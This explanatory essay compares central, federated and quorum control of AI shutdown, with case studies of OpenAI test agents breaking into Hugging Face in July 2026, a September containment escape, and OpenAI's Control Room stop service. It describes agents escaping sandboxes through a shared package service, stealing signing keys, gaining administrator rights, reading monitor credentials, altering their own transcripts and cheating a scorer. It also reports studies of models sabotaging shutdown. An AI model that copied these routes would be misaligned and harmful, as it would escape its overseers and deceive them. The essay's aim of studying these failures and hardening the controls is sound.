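# Central, Federated and Quorum Control of AI Shutdown: Safeguard or Single Point of Compromise?

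## Control planes and three ways to arrange them

A control plane is the set of systems that decides what other computers may run, with what access, and when they stop. The computers that do the permitted work, such as running an AI model or serving a website, make up the data plane. The terms come from networking, where one part of a router chooses the paths and another forwards the traffic. Cloud companies now use "control plane" for the services that start, configure and shut down thousands of machines.

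A railway has the same division. Trains carry the passengers, while signallers and their equipment control which trains may enter each stretch of track and can stop any of them. Someone who took over the signal box could stop every train in the region, or send two onto the same line, without boarding one.

In AI systems, the division runs very close to the model itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, separates a model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request to send one, and the program, which holds the email account, sends it. Because that program is conventional software, revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model produces. A stop therefore depends on who controls the program's permissions, and that control sits in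 the control plane. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gathered much of that control into Control Room, a central service for stopping models.

Putting the power to shut down an AI system in one place is appealing because everyone knows where the switch is in an emergency. It also creates a single point of compromise, a component that gives an attacker control of the whole system if captured. An intruder who controls the component that issues stop orders may be able to suppress them or issue them at will. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how the stop works, who is attacking and how many parties must agree.

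### Orders and permissions

Stop authority is the power to order a running system to halt. Run permission is an authorisation that a system needs to keep operating and that lapses unless someone renews it. If no message arrives, a system under stop authority keeps running, so an attacker who wants that outcome only has to block the order. A system under run permission stops, so the same attacker has to obtain or fake a renewal. Railways use both. A red signal is a stop order, but many modern trains also carry permission to travel only as far as a set point, and they halt there unless it is extended.

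Designers also choose whether a system stops (fails closed) or continues (fails open) when the controller is unreachable. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a design for governing fleets of software agents, fails closed. Agents may keep computing while disconnected, but nothing they produce takes effect until the authority has verified it. The paper rejects the usual workaround of letting agents act on a stored copy of an old permission, because that replaces a visible outage with agents silently acting on different versions of the rules.

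This rule is defensible for business records but harder to defend in a hospital, where a pause can injure someone. A common compromise is to let each permission last for a set time. If permissions last ten minutes, a system whose owner refuses to renew may run for up to ten more minutes, and a ten-minute controller outage halts every system that depends on the controller. One-minute permissions stop a system sooner after a refusal, but they also halt it sooner after a harmless network fault.

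### One controller, several, or a group

Under centralized control, one controller with one owner holds the authority. Under federated control, several controllers each hold authority over their own domain and accept one another's decisions to some degree. A company that runs its models on three rented clouds has roughly this arrangement, since each provider can stop what runs on its own machines and may or may not act on a warning from the other two. Under quorum control, also written k-of-n, an action takes effect only when at least k of n separate parties approve it. Real systems mix these arrangements. For instance, a central controller may accept its most drastic commands only from a quorum.

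*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which maps the emergency powers built into blockchain systems, finds that concentrated authority can respond quickly but looks more arbitrary, while a full vote brings legitimacy but may come too late in a fast-moving incident. Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens pegged to the dollar, can freeze an address with their own keys. On the Sui blockchain, holders of 90.9% of the stake voted for a targeted remedy worth $162 million after the Cetus theft of May 2025. The paper treats the breadth of a stop as a separate choice: a narrow freeze spares uninvolved users but needs better tools and more careful evidence than a general halt.

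A system may also have no controller at all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running AI models at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in centralised clusters, which gives governments a concrete place to intervene. A true peer-to-peer network, in which volunteers' machines share the work directly, might offer no such place. Ordinary good engineering also makes systems somewhat harder to stop from one place. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating criticism of a design, and that they plan for services to survive someone pulling the power supply. Spare machines in the data plane mean that a shutdown has to reach more places, while spare controllers can make the shutdown more dependable, provided they do not all fall to the same attack.

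### Attackers and their aims

An outsider starts with no access and has to break in or steal someone's credentials to capture a controller. The outsider can also flood or cut the network to make honest controllers unreachable. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, judged this kind of attack generally easier than gaining control of a working machine. It may be enough to prevent a shutdown that depends on a stop order arriving.

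An insider, such as an employee, a contractor, or an administrator under threat, has valid access. Identity checks don't stop insiders, because their identity is genuine. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a bank employee who signs off high-value transactions and goes rogue. The employee can do this without breaking any of the bank's software.

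The remaining attacker is an AI system running on the infrastructure where it would have to be stopped. It starts inside the data plane with whatever credentials its task requires, and it may be able to read the stop mechanism's code or settings. It may also influence the logs and test results people use to judge whether to stop it. Perez reviews the evidence that models behave this way. In more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those trials used contrived situations. On a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, among the lowest rates for any misbehaviour tested, and nobody has a rate for real deployments. I would not rely much on any of these percentages as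 forecasts.

The weaker finding is enough for a designer, because if models sometimes resist, they should not have access to the credentials for the stop mechanism.

These attackers may have three aims. They may try to prevent a stop, so that a halt people have ordered never takes effect. They may forge permission, so that a system runs or gains access without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Or they may cause a false stop, halting a system when nothing needed stopping. Perez recounts a small false stop from a real deployment, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. That agent was too easy to stop, but making a stop harder to fake usually makes it easier to block.

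### The threshold rule

Under quorum control, that trade depends on how many approvals a stop needs. If it needs k of n, an attacker can forge a stop by capturing k parties, or block one by capturing n−k+1, which leaves fewer than k honest parties. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) gives matching limits for digital signatures that a group makes jointly. The signing key stays secret through k−1 captures, and at best the group can still sign after losing n−k members.

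Cryptography can enforce such a threshold without relying on anyone's good behaviour. The NIST bulletin gives an example in which a dealer splits the secret number 6 among five friends. The dealer takes the formula 6 + 9x + 8x², keeps only the remainder after division by 11, and gives each friend the result for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The shares are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three friends can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Two shares reveal nothing about the secret because they are consistent with every possible value. More complex schemes let the members compute pieces of a signature separately, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

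Now give each party a 10% chance of capture, independent of the others. The chance that an attacker holds at least three of five is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. The same method fills in the other rules:

| Rule for a stop | Captures to block it | Chance of a block | Captures to forge it | Chance of a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
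| Any one of five | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |
| Two of five | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| All five | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |

A three-of-five quorum does better than a single controller at preventing both false stops and blocked stops. It is not necessarily the best choice, because the two failures are rarely equally harmful. Where a false stop is a nuisance and a blocked stop is a disaster, a two-of-five quorum may be better.

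The columns swap meanings when the parties approve continued running instead of shutdown. If a renewal needs k of n approvals, an attacker who captures k parties can keep a dangerous system running, and one who captures n−k+1 can halt a harmless one. Requiring only one of five parties is therefore cautious for shutdown but reckless for run permission, since a single captured party could keep a dangerous system running.

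In the table, federated control can do badly on both forged orders and incomplete halts. If every domain obeys a stop order from any of five controllers, an attacker who captures one controller can forge an order for all the domains. If a complete halt needs each controller to stop its own domain, an attacker who captures one can prevent a complete halt. In either case, the chance that at least one controller is captured is 41%. The second failure is milder because four domains still stop, but that helps little if the AI system can move its work to the fifth.

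The calculation also leaves out people's reluctance to use a stop. An escalator's red button is a one-of-n stop because anyone present can press it. Perez describes a case in February 2026 in which an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the button, even though no attacker had captured any of them. He died ten days later.

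### When the parties are not independent

The favourable result for three of five rests on two assumptions. The first is that each of the five parties is as well defended as a single controller would have been. Splitting control gives an attacker more places to try, and an organisation that spreads one security budget over five sites may leave each site weaker. If each party's chance of capture rose from 10% to about 25%, three of five would fail about as often as the single controller. The NIST bulletin states more generally that a threshold alone does not imply better security than a conventional design.

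The other assumption, independence, matters more. If there is also a 2% chance that a single flaw, such as a bug in software they all run, compromises all five parties at once, the chance of failure under the three-of-five rule becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%, more than three times the earlier figure. Adding more parties helps little if the flaw reaches them too. Under a five-of-nine rule, the independent part of the risk drops to about 0.09%, but the total is still about 2.1% if the flaw reaches all nine.

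Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) calculate that a three-server group whose members each fail 1% of the time works correctly 99.97% of the time, if the failures are independent. They explain that failures are often not independent in practice, because faults cluster around software updates and a newly discovered vulnerability exposes a whole class of machines together. For example, Signal's key recovery service spreads trust over machines with special protective hardware, and a weakness in that hardware raises the risk for the entire platform.

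Castro and Liskov say that for machines to fail independently under attack, each should run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, and have a different root password and administrator. Few organisations go that far, and even different software can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found when they tested separately written versions of a program. Redundant parts failed together in Triton, an attack on a safety shutdown system with three voting processors. So a quorum whose members share a login system or a software supplier has fewer independent votes than members.

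### Members that fall silent and members that lie

Counting approvals for one order is fairly simple. Keeping a common record is harder, because the controllers must agree on whether a system is stopped or has resumed. Computer scientists call this task consensus, and the number of controllers it requires depends on how they fail.

If members can fail only by falling silent, and up to f of n may do so, the remaining n−f must be able to decide. Any two groups of that size must share a member, or a broken network could let one group record "stop" and the other "resume". Two such groups overlap in at least n−2f members, so n must be at least 2f+1 to guarantee a shared member.

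A Byzantine fault is worse because the component sends false or contradictory messages. The shared member might send each group a different message, so the overlap must contain more members than could be faulty. This means n−2f must exceed f, so n must be at least 3f+1. Castro and Liskov reach the same number with a different argument. The group must act after n−f members reply, but the f that have not replied may be working correctly and only slow, in which case f of the replies received may be false. The other n−2f replies must outnumber the false ones.

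The name and the original result come from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals around a besieged city who can communicate only by messenger. In a group of three, the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell which of the other two is lying. With a fourth general, a majority of the reports settles it.

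Unforgeable signatures remove the difficulty in the 1982 setting, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders exposes himself. But that setting also assumes the generals can detect a missing message. On the internet, a late message and a withheld one look alike, so Castro and Liskov's protocol needs 3f+1 members even though it authenticates its messages. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) collects the limits for different networks. If messages may be delayed for a long time before the network settles, a group of N members tolerates up to (N−1)/2 silent members or (N−1)/3 Byzantine ones. If every message arrives within a known time, the Byzantine limit rises to (N−1)/2.

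Five controllers on an ordinary network can therefore keep a consistent record with up to two silent members, but with no more than one that lies. The three-of-five approval rule withstands two captured controllers, but a design that also stores the result in this shared record withstands only one, because it is only as strong as the weaker rule.

### Authentic orders with harmful contents

None of this machinery can detect that a properly authenticated order is malicious. Lamport and his co-authors wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they called that condition hard to formalise, since it requires saying precisely what a bad plan is, and did not attempt it. Their algorithms ensure that all the working processors use the same input, even if that input is nonsense. For important inputs, they recommend several separate sources, such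 as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

Castro and Liskov's file system has the same gap at the user's end. An authorised user can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest machine will store it. They restrict what each user may do and ensure that revoking a user's access takes effect consistently across all the honest machines. These measures limit the damage and help with recovery, but somebody still has to notice the bad data.

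He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the argument to control planes whose approvers are AI systems. In their example, an operator proposes to expand a service account from read-only inspection to write access on live systems. Every approver proves its identity, examines the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs. The quorum approves, and the change breaches the isolation meant to protect the control plane. The approvers all made the same error, and no attacker had captured any of them. He and Yu expect such errors to coincide when approvers share a model, training data, prompts or sources, and they want designers to measure how often that happens before counting extra approvers as extra protection. Under a three-of-five rule, an unsafe request can pass with one captured approver and two others that misjudge it in the same way.

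Human approvers are also vulnerable to a version of this if they all rely on the same screen to see what they are signing. The threshold rule sets the number of approvals an attacker needs but doesn't determine how many the attacker can get by asking for them.

Five questions make one control plane comparable with another, and each of the eight cases, from the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents to government shutdown orders, answers all of them:

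1. Who can stop or permit activity?
2. What does one captured part give an attacker?
3. What happens when the controller is unreachable?
4. How fast does a stop take effect?
5. What did the people responsible change afterwards?

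## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator rights. Agents also took over administrative systems inside OpenAI, once before the intrusion, once during it and again on 19 July. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do any of this. The agents started in the data plane, as ordinary workloads in a test environment, and ended up with credentials that could start and stop other workloads.

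The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

The best figures for the scale of the intrusion come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is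 publicly available.

### One package service behind many sandboxes

The sandboxes were separate, but they installed software from the same internal copy of a package service called Artifactory. OpenAI had set it up so that agents would not need to contact public software sites directly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces most of what followed to this service. Agents left notes for one another in it, at first using a shared credential that OpenAI had issued for installing packages. They used flaws in the service to reach the internet, and eventually became administrators of the service.

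This was the kind of common-cause failure that undermines a quorum. More sandboxes gave no extra protection, because what one agent discovered was soon available to the others. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

OpenAI had installed Artifactory as a convenience for its test environments. But the service determined what the sandboxes could reach, so it was part of the control plane, whether or not anyone had classified it as such.

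Agents first gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June and kept them until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. They regained those rights on 13 July by stealing the key the service used to sign credentials. Anyone who holds a signing key can create new administrator credentials, so deleting an intruder's accounts does not end the intruder's access. Six days later, agents running a different research model found the stolen key material, which the earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and made themselves administrators too.

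### Administrator rights at both companies

OpenAI reports that in the takeover on 19 July, agents went beyond the package service and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster in its research environment. Kubernetes is a control plane in the sense used here, because it starts, places and stops programs across a group of machines. Its administrator can generally halt or replace anything that runs on the cluster. The agents also read 956 entries in a central store of passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

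Reading a sensor's credentials falls far short of switching the sensor off, and the same tool had raised an alarm less than three hours earlier. But a monitor is a poor check on a system if an intruder who compromises that system also gains access to the store holding the monitor's credentials.

The most damaging concentration of privilege at Hugging Face was one shared identity. The company published a minute-by-minute timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the IT company noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A connector that gave access to several internal clusters had its own account. A provisioning error had put this account in a group with unrestricted rights, so one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters.

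The two companies describe the result slightly differently. OpenAI counts administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged foothold in a second, and it describes the first use of the connector's credential as a read-only inventory. Elsewhere, the same report refers to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. These accounts are compatible if the broader one describes what the connector's identity permitted and the narrower one describes what the agents demonstrably did with it. The broader account matters more for judging the design, because the next holder of that credential might have used all the access it allowed.

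The agents also exploited two other keys. One agent used signing material taken from Hugging Face's systems to forge a credential and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The agents used a key to the company's private network to enrol an outside machine in it, and from there they copied source code that the network boundary would otherwise have protected. In each case, the systems that checked the credentials worked normally and accepted them.

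The agents took relatively little given their access. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached production. The agents' narrow interests probably limited the damage more than any control did. An attacker with the same rights could have tried to cause a false stop or prevent a real one on those clusters.

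### Early alerts and late stops

OpenAI received the first warnings, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an intrusion into its systems and end it.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged network scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that intruders had administrator rights over the package service, which had crashed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy on 6 July |
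| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder in its clusters | Cut the intruder's network access |
| 19 July | OpenAI's tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, blocked the test entirely and cut research network access |

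The decision of 27 June stands out because responders advised against a stop, although they had the authority to advise one and had already linked the scanning to agents that were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The alarm may have seemed tolerable because a test that asks models to attack software normally sets off security alarms. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not see the significance of this communication in early July. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

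Heavy use by the agents crashed the package service late on 4 July, and the people repairing it found accounts that they had not created. The alert had not led to this discovery. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about, but left its cybersecurity tests and the incentives unchanged. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Early the next day, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

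At Hugging Face the agents moved much faster than the defenders. They went from running code on a single machine to administrative access in under 13 hours. About 46 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face machine and the last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut the network. According to noze, several security systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority or connected them. AI-assisted analysis of those signals eventually exposed the intrusion.

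Cutting the network removed the agents from Hugging Face but did not stop them. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it did not know that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

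The intrusion exposed a weakness of federated control in which each domain can expel an intruder but has no authority over the domain it came from. Hugging Face had recognised the attack and OpenAI could shut the agents down, but for a week after the network cut nobody connected the attack with OpenAI. A fast way to ask other organisations whether the agents were theirs would have helped more than another firewall.

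The tests could continue without anyone renewing permission. Each run went on until it used up its budget, it failed or someone ended it, so it kept running if responders missed an alert or hesitated. In the terms used for unreachable controllers, this arrangement failed open. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity at Hugging Face fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped, but it cannot have been because of OpenAI's response to the intrusion, since OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

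Responders were slow to stop the agents on 19 July, even after the alert. The monitoring tool flagged the activity at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin ending runs until 17:37. Meanwhile, the agents read the store of secrets, took over the machine that ran the package service and created a new administrator account. Over the following hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. OpenAI did not report that all workloads from the research model's family were shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. It had the authority to stop everything on the first day, but it had no quick way to find everything it needed to stop.

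### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters. A severe alert now pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the material because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company finished the work on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A response plan that depends on an outside provider's permission gives that provider control over the response.

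OpenAI first removed the package service from the affected research environment. It says its longer-term plan is to put high-risk agents in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, and to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The company also committed to deciding in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. It has since adopted rules on when a monitoring alert must lead to a pause, and a central stop service called Control Room.

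The network changes address the July failure most directly, because they are designed on the assumption that a service or even a whole cluster will be compromised, and are meant to leave an intruder few ways out of it. Whether the layers are independent will depend on who administers them and where their keys are kept. The same question arose with the store of secrets on 19 July.

### The outside investigation

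Much of this account comes from the two companies. The outside inquiry covered little beyond the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits. OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the takeover of 19 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR reports that, except where its text notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

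The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, which they needed to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

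In July, noze pointed out that nobody independent had confirmed the forensic evidence, and METR's inquiry did not set out to confirm it. The public has only OpenAI's word for the administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July, although a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing loss. The intrusion at Hugging Face is better supported, because Hugging Face and OpenAI described it separately and their accounts broadly agree. On 25 September, a group of outside researchers published more evidence in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They followed chains of public web links, each holding a fragment, and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads of code and data that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings but had not known about the list of links, which had stayed online for over two months.

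### Cheating on a test

All the investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but they differ on how. Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because it could read the agents' recorded reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their purpose from the outside.

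Many agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal runs, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. They did not submit them because they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject codes obtained without solving the task. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

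None of this shows that the agents wanted to avoid shutdown. Some volunteered for experiments that risked their own runs, and several crashed or ended their runs while gathering information for the others. Published experiments have found models interfering with shutdown mechanisms, and the July case adds nothing to their estimates of how often that happens. It does provide evidence that agents can reach the systems that would issue a shutdown. An agent trying only to finish a task could still disable a stop mechanism that was in its way. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway because they thought it would help their peers.

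The agents' attempts to alter their own records are more worrying for anyone who has to decide whether to shut them down. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. The examples were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a transcript is weak evidence that an agent with this much access behaved properly.

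The conditions were also unusually permissive. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but less so about internal research, where companies run their newest models with fewer restrictions.

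OpenAI expects outside attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately, in attacks more sophisticated than July's. It advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment, and to add controls that prevent and detect such attacks.

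## Control Room: OpenAI's central service for stopping models

On 18 August 2026, five weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced a stricter rule for responding to alarms about its models. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

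Under the rule, which OpenAI set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), responders no longer have to make a case for stopping a run, because doubt is enough. The rule's effect depends on what they count as a false alarm. An alarm can be accurate and still have an explanation that sounds harmless, as in June, when staff traced real network scanning to a hacking test and let the test continue. The new rule would have required a pause that day if read strictly, but would have changed nothing if read loosely.

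Control Room takes the decision to stop a model away from the person with the most reason to let it continue. OpenAI's earlier monitor for long-running sessions could pause a model and alert its user, but that user, who wanted the task finished, could judge the alarm false and resume the work.

The alarms come from several layers of automated monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools, because OpenAI had concluded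 that the then-unreleased model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. Responders then have another 30 minutes, so up to an hour can pass before a pause even if everyone follows the rule. If nobody answers the page, the rule alone does not stop the model.

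### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

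The alert arrived well within OpenAI's target, but halting the run took about ten times as long as detection. If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule gave responders half an hour to clear it or pause the run, and the run continued for two hours past that limit.

An automatic stop can even slow people down, because someone who acknowledges an alert and expects the software to end the run has little reason to check that it did. Whether or not that happened on 20 September, a stop system should confirm that the job has stopped producing output, and page someone again if it has not.

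OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the activity was safe enough. According to a company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and monitoring did detect the breach. But detection only helps if a halt follows, and neither assumption covered that step.

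The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. It abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run. Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the models in offline environments.

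During the pause, OpenAI proposed a more lasting change. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Continued training would then require something closer to run permission.

### How Control Room stops a job

By 10 November, OpenAI had announced a central service to make the halt itself more dependable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives the sequence in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026):

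1. Control Room registers each research job, such as a training run, an evaluation or a batch of data processing, under an identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model and returns its text. The engine checks that the job has permission to run before it produces anything.
3. If the monitoring system finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. For lesser problems, it can alert staff and leave the job running.
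4. When the job next asks for output, the engine finds the mark and refuses the request.

An agent cut off in this way cannot choose another action. The program around it may still be running, with files open and connections live, but it receives no new instructions from the model. The agent's earlier actions remain in effect after the halt. An ordinary program that the agent started on another machine will keep running, and any account it created will still work until somebody deletes it.

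OpenAI put the stop check in the engine rather than in researchers' own code. Every training or testing job has to use the engine to get any output, so the check also covers jobs whose developers never thought about shutdown. Research teams write many different programs for these jobs, and if each program needed its own stop feature, one that was missing or outdated would leave a gap. An agent that can run code may also be able to alter the program that launched it, including any stop feature in it.

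The check also remains in force when a sandbox fails, because an agent that escapes still depends on the engine for its next decision. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. The check works only on engines that enforce it, so it would not apply to a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

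Central registration may matter more than the speed of the halt. During the July incident, OpenAI needed days to find all the workloads it wanted to stop, and a fast stop order is little use against a job that nobody can identify. The benefit of registration depends on whether the register is complete and whether a job can obtain model output without appearing in it.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

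The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. Checking with Control Room before every request would put a heavy load on the service, so the engine can reuse an answer for a short time. A job that sends ten requests a second would need 350 checks in 35 seconds, and a cache could reduce that to one. If the cache records "permitted" just before a stop order arrives, the job can continue until that answer expires.

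The stored answer is in effect a permission to run that expires very quickly, much like a short-lived web certificate. *Authority at Commit Time* rejects stored permissions altogether, but Control Room allows an old rule to remain in use for about half a minute.

OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to be immediate. This would save little time overall, because 35 seconds is about 1% of the hour that can pass between a first concern and a pause under the August rule. The delay matters more when the monitoring system triggers the stop automatically, and when many agents are working at once. If 700 agents each continue for 35 seconds, they do almost seven hours of work in total.

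A shorter cache lifetime has the usual price of a shorter permission, since a brief network fault would halt more jobs.

Control Room fails closed. If the service breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until the service recovers. On 20 September, by contrast, a stop mechanism failed and the run carried on.

The engines refuse a job's requests when Control Room itself fails. But if the monitoring system crashes or overlooks a problem, Control Room receives no stop order, and the engines continue to accept the job's requests. So Control Room would have ended the September run if the fault lay in carrying out the stop order, but not if the monitoring system never sent one. OpenAI could close this gap by making each permission depend on a recent signal that the monitoring system is working, though harmless faults would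 then halt more of its research.

### Control Room and the threshold arithmetic

Control Room is a clear case of centralized control because one company owns the service, the engines and the monitoring system that sends the orders. In the earlier table, an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing a single controller, but the table doesn't cover attackers who only make the controller unreachable.

Suppose an attacker also has a separate 20% chance of cutting the controller off. The chance of doing at least one of the two is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The results for one controller, and for a group of five controllers that each face the same risks, are as follows:

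| Design | Attacker can keep a dangerous job running | Attacker can halt a harmless job |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, fails open | 28% | 10% |
| One controller, fails closed | 10% | 28% |
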